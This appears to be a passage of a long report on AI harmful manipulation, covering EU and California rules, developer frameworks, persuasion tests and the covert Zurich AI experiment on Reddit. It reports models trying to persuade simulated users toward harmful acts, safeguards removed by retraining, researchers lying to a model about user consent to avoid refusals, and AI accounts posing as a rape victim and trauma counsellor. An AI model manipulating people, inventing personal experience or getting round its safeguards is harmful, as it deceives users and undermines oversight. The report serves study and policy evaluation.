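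The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that in March 2026 they discussed how to define realistic scenarios of harmful manipulation, for example through chatbots, apps or widely distributed AI content. Defining scenarios is the first of the steps above. By then, the duty to assess systemic risk had applied for seven months. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the next meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

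The Commission gained the power to fine these developers two weeks later. No fine for manipulation appears to have been made public so far, under either the ban or the systemic-risk rules. The lack of public fines is weak evidence about how well companies comply, because the AI Office can also request documents and press for changes without announcing it.

### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. Its definition of harmful manipulation starts like the Code's, with "the strategic distortion of human behavior", but the rest is different.

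| | Code of Practice | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the manipulator distorts | Behaviour or beliefs | Behaviour |
| Targets | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Public opinion and democratic processes |
| Means | Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, especially in conversation | Influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns |
| Exploitation based on protected characteristics | Included | Not mentioned |

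Every example in OpenAI's version is a campaign that people organise with a model's help. The list is not exhaustive, but the Code's wording better fits a chatbot that misleads a minister or flatters millions of its users into bad decisions. OpenAI's examples also support its preferred safeguard, which is to investigate and ban the accounts behind a campaign. But ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 involved no malicious account to ban.

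OpenAI sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. Its section on manipulation says only that its approach "remains exploratory", that "this risk tier" may change substantially, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation.

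This is difficult to reconcile with the Code, which requires signatories to estimate every risk they identify and set measurable tiers for all four specified risks. The early state of research does not seem to be the obstacle, since OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. The best defence is that the AI Office might have seen tiers that the public has not, because the Code lets companies publish a summary and give the Office the full framework. But unpublished tiers would not resolve the problem, because OpenAI admits that it does not yet estimate the risk.

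OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk may also make manipulation look less important. Its figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident come from California law. EU law has no such figures and counts damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. OpenAI does not treat the figures as a minimum, but nearly all manipulation would fall below them.

### Other developers and METR's template

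Google DeepMind also calls its work on manipulation exploratory, but it has written a threshold and tested models against it. This is closer to what the Code requires, but the company has not published an alert score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is measurable. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 divides risks into malicious use and loss of control. Manipulation could fall under either category but is not named in either.

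METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that the difficulty extends beyond one company. The template gives example tiers for the other risks. A model reaches the cyber tier, for instance, if it solves half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. For manipulation, METR wrote that a measurable tier "should be defined" and copied the Code's definition, but left an ellipsis in place of the tier. The ellipsis remained in a revised version from November 2025.

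METR suggested that developers avoid training or instructing a model to influence users' opinions secretly, publish the model's standing instructions, and work with companies whose products reach large populations or important decision-makers. The November version adds monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. None of these safeguards depends on a capability score, so a developer could adopt them all today.

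METR's two example tests are less helpful because both measure the effect of a single text, while the Code puts particular weight on conversations. One is Anthropic's 2024 study of how persuasive its models' written arguments are, and the other is an academic study of AI-written propaganda articles. In the November version, METR also treats extreme or superhuman persuasive ability as one sign that a model could sabotage the company that built it, presumably because such a model could talk employees into helping. A developer using the template might therefore have to watch for very high persuasive ability when assessing control risks, even if it leaves the manipulation tier blank.

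### California's law on catastrophic risk

OpenAI's document must also satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

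Manipulation is not on that list, so a developer can comply without mentioning influence operations or elections. Anthropic's compliance framework for the Californian law, announced in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. OpenAI's decision to include manipulation in its joint document therefore reflects EU requirements more than Californian ones.

Some manipulation could still qualify because of the crime it is used to commit. The law counts theft by false pretences as theft, which would cover a model that defrauded people on its own initiative. A model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls can also trigger a duty to report the incident to the state. Recent romance and investment scams would not count, because people run them and each one is far too small. AI-related losses in the FBI's figures for 2025 totalled $893 million,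 which would fall short of the Californian threshold even if one model had caused them all in a single incident.

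## Whether testing a model can measure the risk

The EU's Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, while OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Supporters of OpenAI's view say that the risk depends mostly on who uses a model, whom they target and how they reach them, and that tests before release include none of these factors. Opponents answer that a model can do little harm through manipulation unless it is good at influencing people, and that developers can measure that ability.

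Both claims can be true, because an ability can be necessary for a harm without determining how much harm occurs. It is hard to know how much ability a particular harm requires. The Russian operatives who wrote to schools in Peru needed only a plausible letter, so a low score on a persuasion test would not have ruled out their operation. Talking a wary official into a disastrous decision probably takes far more skill, so a low score is reassuring about that kind of harm if the test measures the right ability.

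### From a survey answer to a harm

In a typical trial, people move a slider some number of points after talking to a model. Treating this as evidence of severe harm requires several assumptions, some much better supported than others.

A persuasion test measures changes in belief only if participants' answers reflect what they believe. Participants might instead say they agree out of politeness, or because they sense what the researchers want. A control group does not solve this, since nobody tries to persuade its members. The best evidence that beliefs change comes from the comparison with debaters and canvassers, in which Hackenburg and colleagues still found a small AI effect five to ten months later, when politeness is unlikely to have lasted. But most of the original effect had disappeared by then, and the follow-up can't show whether the part that disappeared was ever a change in belief.

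Beliefs then have to lead to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults. Models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition on an issue such as child poverty. Signing meant entering their name and email address on a website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Models can therefore get people to act, at least when the action is easy.

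However, the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to gain signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies). These correlations are imprecise, because a true correlation of about 0.5 is compatible with the data from only 15 combinations, and the eight strategies differed little in the signatures they gained.

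The models also changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but gained signatures mostly among people who already did. A test of opinion change could therefore miss a model that is good at mobilising sympathisers, an ability that someone inciting violence would want.

Tests also use a few minutes of contact to estimate the effect of months of use. The shift measured right after one conversation overstates that conversation's lasting effect, but it may understate the effect of a chatbot that someone consults every day. Suppose one conversation shifts opinion by 13 points and the effect halves every three months. If the effects of monthly conversations simply added up, the total shift would level off at just over 60 points. The real total is probably lower, because people have less room to move after each shift and hear the same arguments again. A 14-minute trial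 cannot show whether it is closer to 13 or 60.

Paid participants differ from real targets mainly because they have agreed to give their attention. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, AI persuaded better than people in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined, so the result does not depend on one type of participant. All the participants had volunteered, though, so such trials are probably a better guide to people who choose to open a chatbot than to people scrolling past a post. Even for chatbot users, the trials differ from ordinary use because researchers tell the model to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) criticises earlier work for this, arguing that it overlooks everyday conversations.

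Average effects may not represent vulnerable people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 people into two groups by the pattern of their answers. The first group, of 44 people, moved by about 4 points on average, and the second, of 40 people, moved by about 44 points. The overall average of 23 points describes neither group well. The division may look sharper than it is, because the statistical method splits people into groups whether or not a clear boundary exists. The second group moved early and then drifted partly back, which suggests that later messages add less.

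If a new model moved the most vulnerable 2% of people by an extra 50 points and had no additional effect on anyone else, the average effect would rise by only one point. Researchers could recruit vulnerable people specifically, but manipulating them would be hard to justify.

The assumption that individual effects add up to social harm has the least support. If two parties use equally persuasive models, the effects may cancel out. A campaign that changes nobody's mind may still do damage by getting existing supporters to take to the streets. Historical cases such as the radio broadcasts in Rwanda show that propaganda can contribute to killing, but researchers can't use them to estimate how many deaths a measured shift in opinion would cause.

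A developer who only wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one can skip that conversion, but the more dangerous model must still score higher. The petition experiments cast doubt on this, because a ranking by opinion change did not predict the ranking by signatures.

### Cheaper ways to test

Automated tests replace the participants, the researchers who rate the messages, or both. Some measure how well a model persuades. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to persuade.

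| Method | Cost and speed | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with people | Thousands of paid participants; days or weeks | Changes in answers and small actions | Short contact, mostly mild subjects |
| Simulated targets | Computing costs; easy to repeat | Changes in another model's answers | The target may not react like a person |
| Model judges | Computing costs; easy to repeat | A model's rating of a text | A persuasive-looking text may change nobody's mind |
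| Attempt to Persuade Eval | 10 to 30 minutes per model | Willingness to argue for harmful ideas on request | Does not measure success |
| Monitoring of real use | Continuing staff and computing costs | Actual conversations and accounts | Starts after release and needs access to the conversations |

### How well simulated targets predict people

A simulated target is usually a language model that researchers have prompted to play a person with a certain opinion. Moore and colleagues compared two targets of this kind with a more structured one, which stores related beliefs as probabilities. When the structured target receives a message, a language model splits it into claims, a formula adjusts the probabilities, and the model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

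The researchers gave each simulated target the starting beliefs of a real participant and compared the outcome with that of another participant who started with similar beliefs. The average error was about 14 points out of 100 for the structured target and 15 for the other two, and using one real person to predict another also gave an error of 15. All three targets therefore did as well as could be expected on this measure, but the comparison covered only one topic and 76 people. An error of 15 points for an individual is also larger than most persuasive effects, so a target could pass this check and still give the wrong ranking of two models by persuasiveness.

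A second check revealed a serious flaw. A very simple persuader repeated one sentence each turn, stating that the claim was true or that it was false, without arguing for it. The two ordinary targets moved more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. One target that was about 3% in favour of letting governments censor the internet stayed there when GPT-5 argued with it, but rose to 92% after the repetition.

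The choice of target also changed which persuader ranked highest. Against five leading models, the repeated sentence ranked first with one ordinary target, second with the other, and last with the structured one. Moore and colleagues assumed that people would resist repetition but did not test this on participants. The assumption seems safe for someone who starts out firmly opposed. If it is right, a developer who relied on an ordinary simulated target could wrongly conclude that its most capable model was less persuasive than a single repeated sentence.

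### How well model judges agree with people

A model judge reads a text and rates how persuasive it is, without playing the target. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge chose the same argument as the majority of human raters 72% of the time, only slightly more often than individual raters did (about 65%). Two human raters agreed with each other 56% of the time, but that figure is a poor baseline for the judge because a majority is more predictable than an individual.

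Agreeing with raters about which text seems persuasive is also easier than predicting who will change their mind. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested its judge on human debates in which people had marked the replies that changed their view, and reports that the judge tended to score those replies higher. This is better evidence than agreement with raters, although people who join a debate to have their views challenged may be unusually open to persuasion.

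### The Attempt to Persuade Eval, step by step

The test uses 600 statements in six categories of 100, which range from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to acts that almost everyone considers wrong, such as mass murder. For each statement it proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays a user who rejects the statement, with a starting belief chosen at random between 0 and 20 out of 100.
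2. The tested model receives an instruction to persuade this user that the statement is right.
3. The two models exchange messages for three rounds.
4. Another model checks whether the tested model refused.
5. If it did not refuse, an evaluator model reads the conversation and decides whether the latest message was an attempt to persuade.
6. The result for each category is the share of attempts, refusals, and replies that did neither.

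The test does not measure how much the simulated user is persuaded, so that user does not have to change its mind as a person would. This kind of test may also be the only ethical way to study the most extreme topics.

The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages, after Kowal and colleagues excluded outright refusals as too easy. It could not grade how strong an attempt was. On a 100-point scale, it matched the intended strength only 2% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they had it judge only whether a message attempted to persuade.

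The test exposed a gap in safety training. GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with 100 clearly harmful acts, but tried to persuade the user to commit such acts in 59 of 100 conversations. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that attempts fell sharply in newer models after FAR.AI disclosed the results to the developers. The improvement did not last at every company. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from February 2026, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made attempts on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful subjects. Gemini 3 Pro made them on almost all, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

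The rates depend heavily on settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of these subjects when it reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length. In a student project, Begmuratov (2026) reran part of the test on four open models and found attempts on 85–100% of conspiracy claims. Safety training was less effective in small models when they wrote in Uzbek, so language may matter as well. A developer that tests only in English with one setting could easily report a misleadingly low rate.

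A low rate also offers little protection against a determined attacker. Further training designed to remove GPT-4o's safeguards cut its refusals on clearly harmful subjects from 9–39%, depending on the subject, to 2% or less. The test also doesn't show what a model does unprompted. When *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed the instruction to persuade, a small open model did not try to persuade on clearly harmful subjects. The Attempt to Persuade Eval therefore measures how readily a model complies with a harmful request, which is narrower than propensity in general.

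### Nine tests of the same models

If automated persuasion tests all measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests, including OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay games, on the same 15 models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. The eight tests with consistent results had an average agreement of 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among the five most capable models, the average agreement was zero, although five models are too few for a precise estimate.

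Repeating most of the tests gave similar results, so random error doesn't explain this. Part of the explanation is that the tests measure willingness as well as ability, because a refusal scores zero, just like a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that gave consistent results. It refused to play MakeMeSay at all.

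Some refusals are hard to spot. In one test, models are told to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. One of the strongest persuaders could therefore score low on this test, and anyone who removed its safeguards would get the full ability. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version without the final safety training, but outside researchers usually cannot obtain one.

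Excluding open refusals raised the average agreement only to 0.34, leaving much of the disagreement in place. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), partly because generally capable models did better on all of them. The manipulation tests hardly agreed with one another (0.03). Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question and reporting refusals separately.

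They also replaced the simulated target with another model in two of the tests, and the rankings stayed fairly similar (0.77 and 0.83). This seems more encouraging than Moore and colleagues' results, but both targets were ordinary language models and may share weaknesses that people don't have. Agreement between them shows that the test is stable, but not that it predicts people's behaviour.

### How many people a comparison needs

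Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model persuades people better than the old one. It assigns people at random to talk to either version. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With a standard deviation of 20 points, which is close to what the large trials imply, detecting a two-point difference requires 2 × 7.84 × 10², or about 1,570 people per group.

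| Difference to detect | People per group | Both groups | Payments at £4 each | Time at 1,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | £12,560 | 3 days |
| 1 point | 6,270 | 12,540 | £50,160 | 13 days |

The payment estimate is based on 20 minutes at £12 an hour. The recruitment rate is realistic because the petition experiments recruited 8,000 people in six days and almost 10,000 in thirteen.

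These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, so cost doesn't justify skipping a trial before a major release. Time is a bigger obstacle if a company updates its model every few weeks. Testing several subjects and countries also requires more participants and more money. Google DeepMind's nine experiments covered three subjects in each of three countries. To detect a one-point difference in each of those experiments, a developer would need about 113,000 people and £450,000 in payments.

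Frequent releases can also hide a gradual rise in persuasiveness. A trial designed to detect a rise of two points has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise of one. If five successive versions each gained a point, trials might show no significant difference between any version and the one before it, even though the model had become five points more persuasive. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing each version with the same earlier model.

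*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* argues that Google DeepMind's early trial of Gemini 3 Pro was too small. The odds of belief change had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide for the result to be statistically significant. FAR.AI considers a real increase the most likely explanation. The estimates point that way but are also compatible with little or no change. Even if half of the 610 participants had talked to each model, with nobody in a control group, the trial could not have reliably detected a difference smaller than about 4.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

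When such a trial finds no significant difference, the developer should report how large an increase the trial can rule out. It would be practical to run automated tests on every version and trials with people before major releases. The automated tests would catch changes in willingness fairly well, but the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on them to catch changes in persuasive ability.

### What monitoring can and cannot replace

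Monitoring avoids several of the assumptions behind a trial. It covers real users, real topics and months of contact, and an investigator can look for the few people whose results an average would hide. It can also reveal problems that pre-release tests have missed, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

Monitoring usually lacks a control group. Logs record what a model wrote and perhaps what the user said next, but not whether a user who sent money or broke off a friendship would have done so anyway. Users who have come to believe something false are also unlikely to complain. Monitoring is therefore good at finding suspicious use but much worse at measuring how far the model changed anyone's mind.

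Rare harms are hard to find even with good software. Suppose a filter checks 100 million conversations a day for severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and such conversations are as common as in Anthropic's data. If the filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 68,000 severe conversations and a million harmless ones each day, so only about one flagged conversation in sixteen will be severe. Looking for patterns across an account helps detect fraud and influence operations, but it helps less when one isolated person is talking to a chatbot.

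Monitoring can't detect anything until someone has been exposed. This is tolerable if harm builds slowly and the company can switch the model off, but much less so if the damage happens within days.

The case for monitoring fails almost completely for models whose weights are public, because the test before release is the developer's last chance to decide whether to publish them. OpenAI faces this problem too, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on their own machines. The model refused nearly every round of MakeMePay, but users can retrain it to comply. Developers therefore have to test what such models can do without their safeguards.

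### Proxies in biology

Developers accept indirect evidence about the risk of biological weapons because they cannot let participants build a weapon. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 people answered written questions about producing a biological threat, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well. Experts graded the answers for accuracy out of ten. GPT-4 raised scores by less than one point, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure the other obstacles to an attack, which include buying materials, months of laboratory work and the chance of getting caught.

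Persuasion tests are in one respect more direct than biology quizzes, because they measure a change in people's answers or behaviour rather than knowledge that somebody might later use. If relying on proxies were enough to make a risk unmeasurable, OpenAI would have to drop biology as well as persuasion.

The later steps toward harm are easier to study in biology than in manipulation. Researchers can test some of them separately, for example by checking whether a model helps novices grow a harmless organism. A correct procedure also works whoever follows it, and few people doubt that releasing a dangerous pathogen would kill. An argument that persuades one audience may fail with another, and even a large change in opinion may have no further effect. This is a reason to be less confident in a threshold for manipulation than in one for biological weapons. It is a weaker reason not to test at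 all, since a developer can still learn whether its new model is more willing to manipulate, or better at it, than the one it already sells.

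## Experiments on people who do not know they are taking part

People who join a persuasion trial know that researchers are watching them, so they may read more carefully than usual or resist a message because they suspect its purpose. The targets of a covert campaign are unaware of it, so researchers who want to know how those targets respond are tempted to experiment on people without telling them. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich did this from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose archived posts OpenAI had used to test its models. The forum has about 3.8 million members, and its rules ban bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments.

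### What the Zurich researchers did

An unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each new post they used to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas, the forum's award for changing someone's mind.

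For every post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the team posted it from one of its accounts, usually within half an hour. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* for *The Washington Post* that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users.

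The number of comments varies by source. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783, the moderators said about 1,700, and a later analysis, *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), covers 1,532.

Some comments included invented life stories. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), a post by the forum's moderators, lists comments written as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment, in a discussion of sexual violence against men, gave a first-person account of being raped at 15 by a 22-year-old woman.

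The researchers also gave false information to the model that profiled users. In its instructions, they told it that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They may have done this to stop the model from refusing.

### The reported persuasion rates

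| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human replies. These figures come from a short draft that was never peer reviewed, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

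The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If users who disliked the replies deleted their posts more often, the exclusions raised the AI's delta rate. The Decoder's count of 137 deltas allows a rough check. If it covers the whole experiment, at most 13% of the 1,061 posts produced a delta, compared with about 15% of the posts the researchers kept. The exclusions may therefore have exaggerated the effect, but they probably did not create it.

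The human baseline is also low partly because it includes hasty remarks, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. In a fairer comparison, with frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas, the generic replies did better than about 96% of them. But most of those commenters presumably did not invent a personal history to suit each argument, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the lies. Users also award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later.

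Profiling users was the most intrusive part of the study, but the experiment was far too small to show whether it helped. Each condition had about 160 posts, and reliably detecting a difference between 16.8% and 18.0% would take about 15,600 per condition.

### The complaint and what followed

A researcher at the university had submitted the project to an ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. According to the university, such advice is not binding. The researchers nevertheless told the moderators that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also say that the committee had reviewed arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised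 ones without consulting it again.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

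Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. By 30 April the university had said the researchers had decided not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they later offered a full apology. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that one of them told a colleague they were receiving dozens of death threats.

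The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. It is unclear how this fits with the formal warning, since the university has not named anyone and the two statements may concern different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation at the time.

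The university does not appear to have announced the outcome of its inquiry, nor Reddit the outcome of its legal demands. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments. Reddit said it would do more to verify that users are human. In November 2026 it still asked for proof only when it suspected a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

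### When researchers may do without consent

Informed consent means that people know what a study involves, including its risks, before they agree to join. Ethics committees sometimes waive it. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, sets out conditions for a waiver. The study must carry only the kind of risk people face in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers must also debrief participants as soon as possible by explaining what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research within a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community.

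The Zurich researchers argued that their scenario was ethical because people on the forum ask others to challenge their views. This does distinguish the experiment from propaganda aimed at people who never asked for a debate. But the forum's rules banned hidden AI, and users had not agreed to argue with a model or to let one search their past posts for personal traits.

#### Minimal risk and human review

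The researchers called the study low-risk. They said they had read every comment before posting it and that none advocated harmful positions. Reviewing the comments this way did not address the harm a false identity can do. A rape survivor may confide in someone who claims to have been through the same thing, and later learn that a model made the story up. Hurst thinks the study probably did not qualify as low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

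A reviewer could easily have rejected every invented biography. The researchers' review therefore supports their claim that they took precautions, but it doesn't show that the precautions were adequate. Hurst admits she might not have foreseen the invented identities if she had reviewed the proposal. Committees could reduce that problem by asking for sample outputs and banning invented personal experience in advance.

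#### Whether another method was available

The researchers said that people had to be unaware of the AI, as they would be if a malicious group targeted them. Telling someone that the next reply comes from a persuasive model would change the situation, but researchers need to conceal only which replies come from AI. They can still tell people that they are in a study. Forum members could agree that some replies over the next few months would come from undisclosed models, with a full explanation at the end.

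Such a study would not need many volunteers. If the true rates were close to the reported 16.8% for generic AI replies and 2.7% for human ones, about 65 posts with each kind of reply would usually be enough to detect the difference. The question could still be studied this way even though volunteers would probably be more suspicious than other users, and the result might therefore understate the effect on people who do not expect any AI replies.

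The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission for the Zurich experiment. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they have a record of helping researchers who approach them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A refusal would have given the researchers a reason to change the design or find another forum.

#### Social value

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research. The subject matters, and evidence from a real forum supplements laboratory trials. According to the draft, no user raised the concern over four months that AI had written the comments. This supports the researchers' warning that bots can blend in, though the early loss of 21 accounts shows that Reddit detected them more readily than its users did.

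The study's design reduced its value, because the results combine the effects of persuasive argument, selection among drafts and fabricated experience. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that the general finding matched earlier laboratory experiments. The study was valuable only for what it added to those experiments, and the decision not to publish it reduced that value further.

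#### Debriefing

The researchers disclosed the study to the moderators and asked to debrief the forum, so they did not intend to hide it permanently. But users learned of it 40 days after the moderators did, partly because the moderators were waiting for the university to answer their complaint. A public announcement also misses people who have left the forum, and does not by itself let anyone withdraw their data.

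The researchers could have sent each author a private message identifying the AI's reply and offering to delete the data. Google DeepMind, by contrast, debriefed everyone in its manipulation experiments at the end. Debriefing would not have made up for the lack of consent, because withdrawing one's data does not undo the conversation.

#### Harm to the forum

The researchers described 10 to 15 comments a day as negligible on a forum that receives about 7,000. That comparison measures the comments' share of the conversation, but even a few fakes can damage trust. Once users know that a survivor's story may be invented, they have reason to doubt genuine ones. A researcher at Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people did not trust that they were talking to humans.

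The groups that the accounts impersonated also have a complaint. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research lists misrepresentation of marginalised groups and damage to public trust in science among the harms. Individual consent could not settle these harms, because they also affect people who never interacted with the bots. Hurst's requirement of community permission therefore matters even if every participant has agreed.

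### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in 2012, Facebook changed what users saw in their news feeds to test whether more or less positive content affected the emotions in their own posts. The experiment covered more than 689,000 users, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The effect was small. When the results appeared in 2014, critics objected that the company had manipulated people's moods without telling them. Defenders argued that Facebook's data policy allowed the experiment. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

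Facebook affected far more people than the Zurich researchers did, and even a tiny change in mood could matter to a depressed user. But Facebook selected among posts that users' real friends had written. The Zurich researchers used accounts that posed as people who did not exist, argued with individuals about their opinions and sometimes used guesses about who they were. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that the Facebook study paled in comparison because the Reddit one "felt a lot more personal".

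Facebook could at least point to terms that its users had accepted, whereas the Zurich researchers knowingly broke the forum's rules. That makes the Zurich researchers' conduct worse, but the terms do little to excuse Facebook. Hardly anyone who accepts a general data policy expects an experiment on their mood, so the policy may protect Facebook legally without securing informed consent.

### Methods that keep consent

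Researchers often compromise by telling people that they are in a study but not exactly what it tests. Those studying fake news, for instance, may say that they are interested in how people read news and explain the real purpose afterwards. This lets people decline to take part, but the experiment is somewhat less realistic because participants know they are being observed, and it excludes anyone who avoids studies.

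Such experiments can last much longer than a single conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

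Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. This does not show that a hidden argument persuades less than an open one of the same length, because a chatbot that waits for a subject to arise may get few chances to argue about it. It also does not refute the Reddit result, since people on r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments. But the study shows that researchers can study people's reactions to hidden persuasion over weeks without placing fake members in an existing community. Participants in such a study can agree beforehand to use an experimental chatbot and to learn its full purpose later.

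Researchers can instead label an AI account openly. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account that introduced itself as an AI agent and commented on videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a network of men's communities online. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or because the account said it was a bot. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Disclosure avoids a false identity, but it changes the reaction researchers want to measure. It also isn't consent, because the people who received the comments had not joined a study.

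Researchers could study hidden AI accounts without deceiving outsiders by building a private replica of a forum, recruiting several hundred people to debate there for a month, and telling them that some members may be AI. They could randomise who receives AI replies and measure opinions again later. The site would lack the reputations and friendships that members of a real forum build over years, and people might not defend their views as seriously among strangers on a temporary site. The warning about AI would also make them more suspicious.

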